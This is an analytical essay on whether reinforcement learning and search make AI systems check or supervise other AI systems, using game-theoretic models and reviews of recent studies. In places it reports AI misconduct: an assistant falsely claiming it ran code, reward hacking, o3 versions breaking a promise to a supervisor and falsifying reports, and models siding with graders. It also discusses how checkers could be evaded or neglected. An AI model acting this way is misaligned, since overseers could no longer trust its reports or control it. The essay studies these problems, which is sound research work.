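# Does Training Reliably Produce AI Systems That Supervise Other AI Systems?

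## What would count as oversight emerging from training

AI oversight means using one AI system to examine another's work or conduct and to correct, reject or report what it finds. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) applies the term to language models that evaluate and supervise other language models, a job that gets harder for people as the models improve. The practice is now common, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes using one model to check another's output as a default tool. Engineers usually build this checking in, but in some experiments it has appeared in systems whose designers did not reward it.

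*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025), from the company Sakana AI and two universities, describes one such experiment. The researchers trained a small language model as a coordinator, which divides a task into parts and assigns them to other models. It earned 0 for a plan that software could not read, 0.5 for a readable plan that led to a wrong answer, and 1 for a right answer, with no separate credit for checking. Early in training, the coordinator assigned sensible subtasks but no reviews. Near the end, its plans included having a second model verify the first one's solution.

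Whether training produced oversight depends on what the designers had already supplied and on what would happen if someone reran the experiment with something changed.

### Training, search and scoring

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Nielsen and colleagues used a common variant that compares each attempt with others at the same problem by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four plans earn 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the successful plans get +1 and the others get −1. Training then pushes the model toward everything in the successful plans. If they happen to contain a review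 step, that step also becomes more likely, at least for that round, whether or not it helped earn the reward.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies, scores them, retains the better ones and repeats. *Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which the candidates are computer programs and a language model writes the alterations. The candidates can also be designs for a team of AI agents. A design search is an automated search over the team's code, prompts or roles that leaves the models' weights unchanged. All these processes exert optimisation pressure, which means they keep what scores better. A behaviour is emergent when it appears because it raises the score, although the designers neither specified it nor rewarded it directly.

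A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use benchmarks both to measure systems and to optimise them. A grader is the program, model or person that scores a system's output. The same grader can serve both purposes. For example, the verifier model in *CompassVerifier* (2025) scores benchmark answers and supplies rewards during training. The choice of grader affects what training achieves. *Agent World Model* (2026) compared three graders for training tool-using agents. Its 4B model scored 51.9 on a test of tool use after training with a language model as the only grader, 55.7 with program code alone, and 64.5 with a language model that was also given the code's findings. A faulty grader can lead to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended.

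### Mistakes and misconduct

Every case of oversight involves a worker, the system that produces the output, and a checker, the system that examines it. What the checker looks for matters a great deal.

Error-checking looks for honest mistakes in a task. On one coding problem in the Nielsen experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5 kept breaking the required format by putting extra information in a title, and adding a much smaller model as a final format checker helped solve the problem. Misconduct-checking looks for rule-breaking, deception or hidden aims. In an example from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), an AI assistant claimed to have run code that it had never run, and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. A separately trained "observer" identified the claim as false.

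Training can teach a system to catch another system's mistakes without teaching it to catch cheating. A grader that scores only final answers indirectly rewards catching a mistake that would have made the answer wrong. But if a worker reaches the right answer by cheating, the score doesn't drop, and a checker that blocks the cheat may even lower it. Evidence that a system catches arithmetic errors is therefore very weak evidence about what it would do if it found another system falsifying a test log.

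Hacking is not always easy to distinguish from a mistake. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises a study of chess-playing models for defining hacking to include moves that were merely unexpected, because a bad move would also fit that definition. A checker that makes this error will raise false alarms, rejecting sound work or flagging it as hacking.

### Checking oneself and checking another

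Much of what the literature describes as emergent verification is a model checking its own reasoning. This is not oversight in the sense above, and a model that is good at one may not be good at the other. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests models on the same error in their own output and in outside text, and finds that most correct it more often in the outside text. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average blind-spot rate of 64.5% across fourteen open models, and finds that appending the word "Wait" reduces it by 89.3%. The models apparently could find these errors but did not do so in their own output.

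In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found something similar in ratings of risk and quality. They held an action fixed and varied whether it appeared in the model's own turn or came from a user in a fresh context. All ten models rated their own actions more favorably in at least some settings. The effect shows up in AUROC, which measures how well ratings separate good cases from bad (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). AUROC was 0.99 when code was rated in a fresh context and 0.89 when a model rated code in the same turn in which it wrote it. Telling a model that it had written the code did not produce the bias by itself.

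This suggests distinguishing systems by their context rather than their weights. A second instance of a model, reading the work in a new context, behaves differently enough from the instance that wrote it to count as another system, though not an independent one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* presents evidence that model judges favour models similar to themselves, and that different models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

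The observer that caught the false claim about running code is only partly separate from the assistant it checks. It answers in a separate role, but it shares the assistant's weights and can draw on the computation behind the assistant's reply. This access seems to help. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports that the observer reached a mean AUROC of 0.907 on tests outside its training data, while two larger outside models trained on the same data reached 0.684 and 0.647. Asking the untrained assistant about its own behaviour gave 0.776. An observer with this access may therefore detect more than an outside model can, provided that someone has trained it to report accurately.

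### Four degrees of specification

Designers can supply more or less of the checking themselves:

1. Written in. The designers create the checking role and fix its place in the process. ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which teams of language models write software, have set roles for programmer, reviewer and tester. When their reviewers review, training gets no credit.
2. Offered. The designers describe a checker, or show one in an example, and the system learns when to use it. DyLAN, a system that assembles its team from a pool of hand-written role prompts, has this form if the pool includes a reviewer.
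3. Rewarded. The designers score the checking itself. The introspective observer belongs here, because its training rewarded answers that matched the assistant's actual behaviour.
4. Emergent. Nobody names checking and nobody rewards it, and it appears anyway because it raises the score. Only this is emergence in the full sense.

The Sakana coordinator's prompt included checking as an option from the start. Its instructions suggest that a step might "refine" an earlier solution, and its worked examples include steps in which one model verifies or checks another's work. The checking looks emergent only if one considers the reward and ignores the prompt. Training determined when the coordinator used checking and in what form, which is a real finding but a smaller one than the paper's phrase "emerge naturally" implies.

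Cao and colleagues come closer. They gave a supervisor agent the job of speeding up code for graphics processors, with no predefined roles for its team. When a lone coding agent kept abandoning a difficult but faster kind of hardware instruction for easier code, the supervisor added a "Disciplinarian" with the power to block such changes. It also created an "Auditor" and a "Challenger". The score measured speed, so nobody rewarded auditing. But no weights changed either, and the supervisor was a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude, whose training text presumably included many examples of code review. It is hard to say how much of the Disciplinarian came from the pressure to write faster code and how much from those examples.

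Prompts can also introduce the idea of checking in less obvious places. In *EvoTeam* (2026), a model reviews how a team performed and decides whether to change its members, and its instructions ask for a description of "verification principles". If a checker appeared in such a team, it would be partly due to that instruction.

The rewards used in training need the same close reading. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) sorts the rewards for teams of language models into eight families. A shared reward for the team's outcome does not specifically reward checking, but a role-specific reward or a reward from a verifier can. Many of the larger systems mix several families, and the mixture can change during training. The developers of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that directs teams of sub-agents, reported using bonuses for parallel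 work that they reduced to zero as training went on. Someone who looked only at the final reward could mistake the parallel work for emergent behaviour.

### Five tests of robustness

Even if checking appears when neither the prompt nor the reward calls for it, it may be a fluke or specific to one model. Five tests help show whether it is, but published experiments rarely include all of them.

The simplest test is to repeat the run. Training and search both involve chance, and the same recipe can produce quite different results. Cao and colleagues ran a rival system, CUDAForge, twice on one task with the same $800 budget. One run's code reached 0.448 times the speed of the expert-written version, and the other's reached 0.283 times. They also ran their own main settings only twice, and acknowledge that this limits any statistical conclusion. Anyone claiming that optimisation reliably produces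 checking needs to count both the runs in which checking appeared and those in which it did not.

Changing the base model, the model from which training starts, shows whether the behaviour was already there. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compares two small models under reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle. Qwen-2.5-3B, which already tended to verify its steps and backtrack, improved far more than Llama-3.2-3B, which did not. After researchers trained Llama on text chosen for these habits, reinforcement learning improved it about as much as Qwen. These habits are forms of self-checking, but reinforcement learning may likewise strengthen a habit of oversight that it could not have created.

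The next step is to test other benchmarks, because changing the tasks can reverse what a system learns. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports two reinforcement learning runs that used the same starting model and method but different training tasks. One model ended up making more tool calls than before, and the other made fewer. For teams, a task's demonstrability seems to matter, meaning how reliably correct reasoning can be told from plausible wrong reasoning. Across the eight benchmarks in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026), teams tended to gain more over their best member where demonstrability was higher. A correlation across eight benchmarks is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a checker is of little use where nobody can recognise a good correction.

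Testing whether a checking step does anything requires removing it, running the system again and seeing whether the score falls. As Zhang points out, when a coordinator calls in an extra agent and the task succeeds, the record of that run cannot show whether the task would have succeeded without that agent. A lower score could still mean only that the system had one fewer model call to work with, so a fair comparison would replace the checker with something that uses about as much compute, such as another independent attempt. Nielsen and colleagues tried removing the worked examples, the custom subtasks and the choice among different models, but they did not remove the checking steps alone.

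The last test is whether behaviour learned in one setting transfers to another without further training. The introspective observer does well on this test. Its training included identifying hidden traits, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and its tests included lying and reward hacking. The Sakana coordinator also kept its advantage on benchmarks absent from its training, but those results measure whole plans and do not isolate the effect of checking. Performance can also drop in a new setting. Khullar and colleagues warn that a monitor tested on fixed examples may look better than it will be when judging actions it has just taken.

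One striking transcript passes none of these tests. It comes from one run of one model on one task, with nothing removed and no second setting, and readers seldom learn how many other transcripts were passed over to find it. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) offers three examples of a model verifying and correcting itself as "strong evidence" that reinforcement learning encourages such behaviour. The examples show only that the behaviour can occur. Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, compare this style of argument with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, when a chimpanzee became famous for signing "water bird" at the sight of a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without knowing it. A worked example containing the word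 "verify" is a similar cue. Summerfield and colleagues recommend publishing, alongside any such anecdote, how often the behaviour occurred and under exactly what circumstances.

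## When a reward makes it worthwhile for one AI to check another

Repeating an experiment can show how often checking appears, but explaining why it appears requires knowing how it affects the score, because optimisation favours whatever scores better. A checker can fix wrong answers, but it can also introduce errors into correct ones and use up time, so it may raise or lower the average score.

### The net gain from a checker

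Suppose that an answer earns 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 otherwise, and that a checker reviews every answer first. Six quantities determine whether the checker helps:

- p, the worker's error rate
- v, the share of those errors that the grader can detect
- d, the share of errors that the checker detects
- r, the share of detected errors that end up repaired
- f, the share of sound answers that the review spoils, for instance when a false alarm leads the worker to replace a right answer
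- c, the cost of the check, in points of score

A review raises the score when the worker has made an error (p) that the grader would have marked down (v), the checker notices it (d) and the repair works (r). That happens on a share p·v·d·r of tasks. Sound answers make up a share 1 − p, and the review spoils a fraction f of them. The net gain per task is therefore

p·v·d·r − (1 − p)·f − c

Suppose a worker gets 40 of every 100 answers wrong, the grader detects every error (v = 1), and checking takes nothing off the reward (c = 0). The checker detects 60% of the errors (24 of 40), and half of those (12) get repaired, but the review also spoils 5% of the right answers (3 of 60). Right answers rise from 60 to 69, a gain of 0.09 per task.

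If the same checker reviews a worker that gets only 10 answers in 100 wrong, it fixes 3 wrong answers and spoils 4.5 correct ones on average, so the score falls by 0.015 per task. The checker breaks even when the worker's error rate is (f + c) / (v·d·r + f), which here is 0.05/0.35, or about 14%. Below that rate, training would push a team to drop this checker.

Better workers therefore weaken the incentive to check, provided that the checker stays the same. But the checker may improve too. One that spoiled half as many correct answers would break even at an error rate of about 8%. However, the errors that remain as workers improve may be harder to notice, especially if worker and checker tend to make the same mistakes.

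A team that can tell hard tasks from easy ones can check only the hard ones. An average error rate of 10% might come from a 40% rate on the hardest fifth of tasks and a 2.5% rate on the rest. Checking everything would still lose 0.015 per task, while checking only the hardest fifth would gain 0.018. So as workers improve, checking may become rarer and more selective before it disappears.

The share of errors that the grader detects matters as much as the worker's skill. If the grader detects half of the errors (v = 0.5), the weaker worker's review still repairs 12 answers in 100, but only 6 of those repairs change the score. The gain drops from 0.09 to 0.03, and the break-even error rate rises to 25%. If the grader detects none of the errors, the repairs add nothing to the score, and the spoiled answers still lower it by 0.03. Errors that the grader misses create no pressure to check, however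 serious they are. These rates differ between kinds of task, which is one reason the measured effect of a review stage depends on the benchmark.

A similar calculation shows how much blocking cheats can lower the score. Suppose a worker does 100 tasks worth one point each, and cheats on 10 of them and gets full marks for those. Honest attempts would have succeeded on 40% of those 10 tasks. If a checker catches 6 of the cheats and makes the worker start again, the worker earns an average of 2.4 points on those 6 tasks instead of 6, so the total falls by 3.6 points. Optimising the score would remove that checker, even if it never raised a false alarm.

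### Opposed interests: the inspection game

In that example the worker doesn't respond to the checker. A worker that gains from breaking a rule might respond, and then each one's best choice depends on what the other does. Game theorists model this as the inspection game, which they have applied to arms control and tax audits.

In one version, a worker gains 1 if it breaks the rule and isn't inspected. If an inspection catches it, the worker gets a penalty of 4 instead. The checker loses 1 for inspecting and gains 10 for catching a violation. A worker that obeys the rule gets 0, as does a checker that skips the inspection.

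If the checker inspects with probability q, a violation earns the worker 1 × (1 − q) − 4q on average, or 1 − 5q, which is positive only when q is below 20%. If the worker commits a violation with probability w, an inspection earns the checker 10w − 1 on average, which is positive only when w is above 10%. In the game's only equilibrium, the checker inspects 20% of the time and the worker commits a violation 10% of the time. At those rates, neither player can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

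Neither the checker's inspection rate nor the worker's rate of rule-breaking can stay at zero. If the checker never inspected, the worker would always break the rule, and the checker would then gain reward by inspecting. If the worker never broke the rule, inspecting would only reduce the checker's reward, so the checker would stop, and the worker would again gain by breaking the rule. Two systems that learn against each other may keep oscillating around the equilibrium rates instead of settling on them.

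Raising the worker's penalty from 4 to 9 halves the inspection rate to 10% but does not change the violation rate, because the inspection rate depends on the worker's payoffs, while the violation rate depends on the checker's. Doubling the checker's reward for catching a violation reduces violations to 5%. If an inspection detects only 60% of violations, inspections rise to 33% and violations to about 17%. If it detects fewer than 20%, even constant inspection won't deter the worker.

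The 10 points for a catch matter most to whether checking emerges, because someone has to supply them. If training rewards only final answers, the checker gains nothing by catching misconduct that doesn't hurt the result. Inspection is then never worthwhile, however often the worker breaks the rule, so the worker always breaks it. Designers can add a reward for catches, but then they are rewarding the checking directly. They also need a grader that can tell a real catch from a false accusation, or the checker can collect the reward by accusing everyone.

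### Several checkers and one reward

Adding checkers can reduce the chance that anyone checks. Suppose that several checkers receive the same faulty work, that one careful review is enough to catch the fault, and that every checker gains a reward of 1 if anyone catches it. Doing the careful review reduces only the reviewer's reward, by 0.2. A lone checker will always do the review. In a group, each checker would prefer that someone else did it, which is the free-rider problem.

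If all the checkers follow the same strategy, they reach equilibrium when reviewing and leaving it to the others have the same expected value. Reviewing is always worth 0.8, so the chance that at least one of the others reviews must be 80%. With two checkers, each reviews 80% of the time and the fault goes undetected 4% of the time. With five, each reviews 33% of the time and the fault goes undetected 13% of the time. With ten, the figures are 16% and 17%.

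Making one checker responsible for the review solves this problem, which is an argument for building that role into the system. Another solution is to give the team a single reward, minus a penalty for every member's effort, so that no checker gains by shifting work to the others. But a shared reward makes it hard to tell which member earned it.

This is the credit-assignment problem, and the earlier example shows how large it can be. With the weaker worker and a grader that detected every error, the review turned a wrong answer right on 12% of tasks and a right answer wrong on 3%. On the other 85%, it didn't change whether the answer was right, but the checker would still share the credit or blame under a common reward. It would take about 220 tasks with the review and 220 without it to distinguish the gain of 0.09 from chance at two standard errors. If the grader detected only half of the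 errors, the gain would fall to 0.03, and it would take about 1,300 of each.

Scoring the same draft before and after the review requires far fewer drafts, because it removes the worker's luck from the comparison. About 70 drafts would be enough to detect the gain of 0.09. Yet few training methods estimate the effect of a single contribution in this way. In a curated pool of 84 entries on teams of language models and related topics, Zhang found 23 that assign credit or training signals to whole agents and two that assign them to individual messages. Only one of those two explicitly estimates what would have happened without the message. Zhang also found no method that explicitly trains a team to decide when to stop, which for a checker means deciding that another review isn't worth doing.

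### The Oversight Game

Some of these difficulties disappear if the worker and the checker have the same goal. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies that situation mathematically and then trains language models in it. At each step, an AI agent with fixed behaviour proposes an action. A player attached to the agent chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", and at the same time an overseer chooses to "trust" or "oversee". A check happens only if the player asks and the overseer oversees, and it can replace the action or shut the system down. The overseer cannot override the action if the player chooses to play, so safety depends on the player's willingness to ask.

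The main theorem assumes that this is a Markov potential game. A Markov game runs over many steps, and the players' choices affect what state comes next. It is a potential game if a single function, called the potential, changes by the same amount as any player's expected reward whenever that player alone changes strategy. Each player's expected reward then equals the potential plus a term that depends only on the other player's strategy.

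The theorem also needs the "ask-burden" assumption that the human's remainder doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. This means the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. If switching to play in some state benefits the agent, the potential can't have fallen. The human's expected reward changes by the change in the potential plus the change in the human's remainder. Since neither change is negative, the switch can't make the human worse off.

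The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the players an identical reward, as the language-model experiments do. The theorem then becomes almost trivial, since anything that raises one player's expected reward raises the other's. Its guarantee also protects the human only as far as the reward reflects what the human cares about, so it doesn't cover harms that the designers left out of the reward. The gain formula similarly leaves out errors that the grader misses.

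Overman and Bayati also give an approximate version for players whose rewards differ slightly. The human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where κ is the largest private difference in reward per step and γ is the discount applied to future rewards. This bound grows quickly as γ approaches 1. They tested a κ of 0.5 in a simulated grid with patches of lava, where γ was 0.99, so the human could lose up to 200 points, equal to the penalty for four steps into lava. The trained players avoided the lava entirely in that test, but the bound didn't guarantee that they would.

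The theorem also does not extend to the inspection game. When the inspector inspects, the other player does better to obey. When that player obeys, the inspector does better to stop inspecting. Without inspection, the other player does better to violate, which makes inspection worthwhile again. A potential would have to rise with each of these switches and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

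Even with identical rewards, two players who learn separately may end up without any oversight. Asking only lowers the reward if the overseer always trusts, and so does overseeing if the agent always plays instead of asking. Never asking and never overseeing is therefore an equilibrium too, and known results on potential games guarantee only that independent learners approach some equilibrium. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe arrangement with minimal oversight exists and that neither player can improve on it alone without giving up safety, but they don't prove that the players will learn it.

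#### The language-model experiments

For a more realistic test, Overman and Bayati used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants use tools such as email and payment services. Claude Opus 4.5 turned each scenario into a small map of safe and risky states, with a probability and a size of harm for each risk. In one scenario, a user hosting a party asks the assistant to open a smart lock for everyone invited by email. The risky states are those in which the assistant identifies the guests and decides how long their access should last.

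Asking and overseeing each carry a 3-point penalty. In the smart-lock scenario, never checking has an expected score of −32 because of the likely harm, and checking at every step scores about −18. The paper reports about +21 for checking only at the two risky states, but that figure seems to leave out most of the penalties for checking. Applying the penalty to both players' choices, as the paper does for constant checking, lowers the score to roughly +11, which is still far above the scores for the other two strategies.

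The agent and the overseer were both copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open language model, each with its own small set of trainable weights. After training, the agent asked at about 99% of risky states and the overseer chose to oversee at 99.8%. At safe states, the agent asked 3.9% of the time on average and the overseer chose to oversee 2.7% of the time, although in one run the agent asked at 19.3% of safe states.

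These averages come from what the paper calls "all 10 successful training runs". Overman and Bayati do not report whether any runs failed, or how many. Mutual neglect is an obvious way for a run to fail, so without the number of failures, the ten successes can't show how reliably training produces oversight.

The players' starting behavior made success easier. Early in training, both already chose oversight at about 85% of risky states and 40–50% of safe ones. Their prompts told them to ask or oversee when an action was risky or a task was unclear. Training raised the rate at risky states somewhat and greatly reduced the rate at safe ones, so its larger effect was to remove needless oversight. Training also began far from mutual neglect, in which neither player chooses oversight. At the first risky state in the smart-lock scenario, oversight avoids an expected loss of 32 points, so asking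 is worth the 3-point penalty as long as the overseer responds more than about 9% of the time.

The task also left out the hardest part of checking, which is examining the work. The overseer only produced a single word, and if the agent had asked, the simulation supplied a safe outcome. In the terms of the gain formula, every check detected and repaired the problem, no check spoiled a sound action, and the reward covered every harm on the map. The training method also scored each decision by the reward at that step alone, which removed most of the credit problem. Under these favourable conditions, two models learned from a shared reward when to arrange a check. The experiment did not test whether they would learn from a reward to carry out a check, or to act against a worker that tended not to ask.

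### Which habits spread in training

The starting rate, here 85%, matters in general because in the simplest mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the effect of training depends on how often a system already checks. In this model, the system checks with probability x, and training adjusts one number that controls x. The size of the adjustment is proportional to x(1 − x) times the gain from checking. For the same gain, the adjustment is about 25 times larger when the system checks half of the time than when it checks 1% of the time, and it is zero when the system never checks.

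A habit's rarity is less of an obstacle in a large training run. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run with more than 100 million attempts. A habit that turned up once in a million attempts would have appeared about a hundred times, although training might still have strengthened a more common habit first.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to measure these pressures. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively why a trait becomes more or less common during reinforcement learning. One prediction is that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, because they can gain from practice in all of them rather than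 in just one.

Training on many kinds of task could favour checking. If a second look raises the reward on most of them, a general habit of reviewing other systems' work should do better than separate tricks for each task. But the framework's example of a general strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and aims for that. The essay *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end even if it is very rare at the start. For it to become dominant, each tenfold drop in its starting frequency requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

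A conscientious checker and one that only seeks reward should behave the same way when the grader detects the relevant errors, but differently when it misses them. The reward-seeking checker looks only for errors that affect its reward, which takes less effort than looking for the others too, so training should favour it over the conscientious one.

### Siding with the grader

Some evidence suggests that training makes models more attentive to their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at four stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. A model that aims for its grader's approval usually behaves like one that aims to do what its developers intend, so the researchers gave the models false beliefs under which the two would behave differently.

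They did this by training copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in code and company leaders who want double ones. Another copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the style of the model's code shifts with the grader's supposed preference, the model is siding with the grader. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it identified the right authority in most tests.

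Across 14 coding evaluations, the o3 versions sided more with the grader as training went on. This increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. The models' behaviour changed much less in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leaders.

Another test of honesty had the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then gave it a task it could complete only by breaking that promise. After reading documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks and company leaders want honesty, a late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time. When the documents swapped those two preferences, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Reading the documents may itself have affected these rates, since both sets pushed the early version's rate well below its previous level. The late version's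 wide gap is harder to explain by that effect, and a similar gap appeared in a test about falsifying reports.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Something about o3's training may matter more than reinforcement learning in general.

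Højmark and colleagues did not have these models check one another, so the consequences for oversight can only be inferred. Their definition of a grader includes a monitor that watches a model after release, and a reward-seeking worker might treat a checker as it would a grader. It would then behave well while it believed that the checker valued honesty and could detect a lie. Without that belief, it might behave like the worker in the inspection game when inspections stop.

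A reward-seeking checker would be harder to spot. It would report the errors its grader can confirm, and it would score at least as well in training as a checker that cared about all errors. If it came to believe that the grader rewarded finished tasks over honest work, it might approve work it had recognised as dishonest. The same method could test for this by training two copies of a checker on opposite descriptions of what its grader rewards and comparing their verdicts on the same work.

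## Checking learned from scratch and checking learned from human text

How much reinforcement learning strengthens a habit of checking depends partly on how often the model checks to begin with. A language model already does some checking before reinforcement learning, because it was trained on code reviews, audit reports, referees' comments on scientific papers and many stories about managers. If a model trained to lead a team starts sending work to a reviewer, the transcripts would look the same whether reinforcement learning created the reviewer role because reviewing raised the score or only made a role learned from human text more common.

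The same doubt applies to groups of agents. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes language-model agents that punish cheats, and even punish agents that let cheats off, and calls this "less surprising, since they are trained on human data". Researchers can avoid the problem by studying agents that were never trained on text, or measure it by changing a model's training text before reinforcement learning begins. Existing studies of the first kind look at agents punishing one another, while those of the second kind mostly look at models checking their own answers.

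### Punishment among agents that have read nothing

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several neural networks, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared game. The closest behavior to checking for misconduct in these games is punishment, where one agent gives up something to make another worse off for what it did.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a game in which eight agents move around a grid eating berries worth 4 points each. The agents start with random weights and see only pixels. A hundred steps after eating a berry of one poisonous colour, an agent starts getting only 1 point per berry. Any agent can fire a "punishing beam" at a nearby agent, which takes 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target.

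In the basic game, agents had no reason to fire at each other. Berries were plentiful, so another agent's poisoning did the shooter no harm. The researchers then added a rule against eating the poisonous berry. An agent that broke the rule appeared to the others in a different colour, and a shooter that hit a marked agent gained 15, nearly as much as from four berries, instead of losing 20.

The agents' behaviour closely followed these rewards. Without the rule, they soon stopped firing and never learned to avoid the poison. With the rule, they first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only then ate less of the forbidden berry. Adding a second rule against a harmless berry gave them more practice at punishing and raised the group's total reward for a period in the middle of training.

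This checking was rewarded rather than emergent, because the game gave agents points for every justified hit. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, points out that the game also defined what counted as an offence. None of the three versions of the game marked offenders without rewarding agents for punishing them, which would have shown whether agents punish identifiable offenders without a reward. It would be surprising if they did, since each hit would lose them 20 points and gain them nothing.

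In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents had to work out the rule themselves. In one of the two games, sixteen agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Berries of one colour grow faster the more of the map that colour covers, so the group does best by agreeing on one. But half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. In the other game, apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. An agent's colour shows what work it last did, so the others can recognise a free-rider.

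Any agent can use a turn to zap another at short range. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards takes away 10 of the target's points and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. All agents see a record of who zapped whom, and each uses it to train a classifier, a small network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent is looking at. The agent gets a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty, normally twice as large, for zapping when it doesn't.

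Groups with this bonus settled on one colour more often than ordinary learners did, and earned more. The ordinary learners got no reward for punishing, but they also zapped, and in the berry game they did so about as often. They zapped mainly to compete, since a frozen rival can't eat the berry that both were heading for. The bonus changed whom agents zapped, making them more likely to target those that planted the wrong colour or didn't plant at all.

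The rules that emerged were not always good. Some groups ended up planting mostly blue berries, which no agent preferred. The group's gains from enforcement also soon faded when the classifiers kept learning throughout training instead of stopping early. One explanation the researchers consider is that a classifier loses the ability to recognise an offence once agents stop committing it.

### What happens without a payment

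In a later paper, *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) consider it unrealistic to assume that agents are rewarded for punishing. In one of their games, two agents collect coins on a small grid. An agent earns 1 point for every coin it takes, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. Standard independent learners could punish each other, but doing so lowered their own reward and earned no bonus. They never learned to punish effectively and kept taking each other's coins. Even a separate punishing network, trained on the agents' total reward, did not learn to punish well.

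Vinitsky's method failed differently. Both agents ended up punishing everything to collect the bonus and never learned to collect coins. With only two agents, each learns what the group disapproves of from its partner and itself, so punishing everything probably reinforced itself. Rewarding catches could cause the same failure in the inspection game.

Tang and colleagues' own method has no bonus, and a formula rather than the agent decides when to punish. A network learns which of the other agent's possible actions would hurt most, and an action that it rates above chance counts as a defection. Under the formula, the agent punishes every defection at first, and less often if earlier punishment hasn't reduced defections. This worked well in the coin game, where the pair's total reward came to 24.6. In that game, identifying defections mattered far more than adjusting how often to punish them.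 The reward fell to 0.01 without the network, but barely changed without the adjustable rate of punishment.

Their proof explains why agents obey punishers, but it assumes that the punishers are there. In a public goods game, five agents each decide whether to put 1 point into a pot, which the game triples and divides equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own point and so loses 0.4. If each of the four others fines a non-contributor by δ, contributing gives the higher payoff when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1. The cost of punishing others cancels out because an agent bears it whether or not it contributes. The cost did matter in simulation, where cooperation with a fine of 0.2 failed if punishing cost 0.5 or more.

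Punishment can help a group once it happens. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) reports that learning agents cooperated more when they could punish, and more with third-party punishment than with direct punishment. But the punished agents may not learn the intended lesson. *NormGym* (2026) gave small networks a task with a hidden rule and public signals showing when agents incurred sanctions. Without penalties, the networks finished the task in at least 98% of runs on a familiar layout, but did so while obeying the rule in fewer than 9%. Adding penalties for violations and collisions cut the share of runs in which they finished to between 11% and 16%, and raised the share in which they finished and obeyed the rule only to between 8% and 13%. A worker that learns from a checker's penalties may just do less work.

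These agents learned from scratch and have no human text to recall, so any punishing they do comes from the game. In the experiments of Köster, Vinitsky and Tang, agents reliably enforced a rule only when the designers had added a reward or a formula. This fits the free-rider problem, but it may also reflect how little such networks can do. No agent in these games examines a piece of work or asks another agent why it did something, so the games are poor evidence about error-checking.

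### How much comes from the text

The most careful experiments on language models concern self-checking. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* compared Qwen and Llama on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For instance, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its work and Llama did not. After 250 steps of identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

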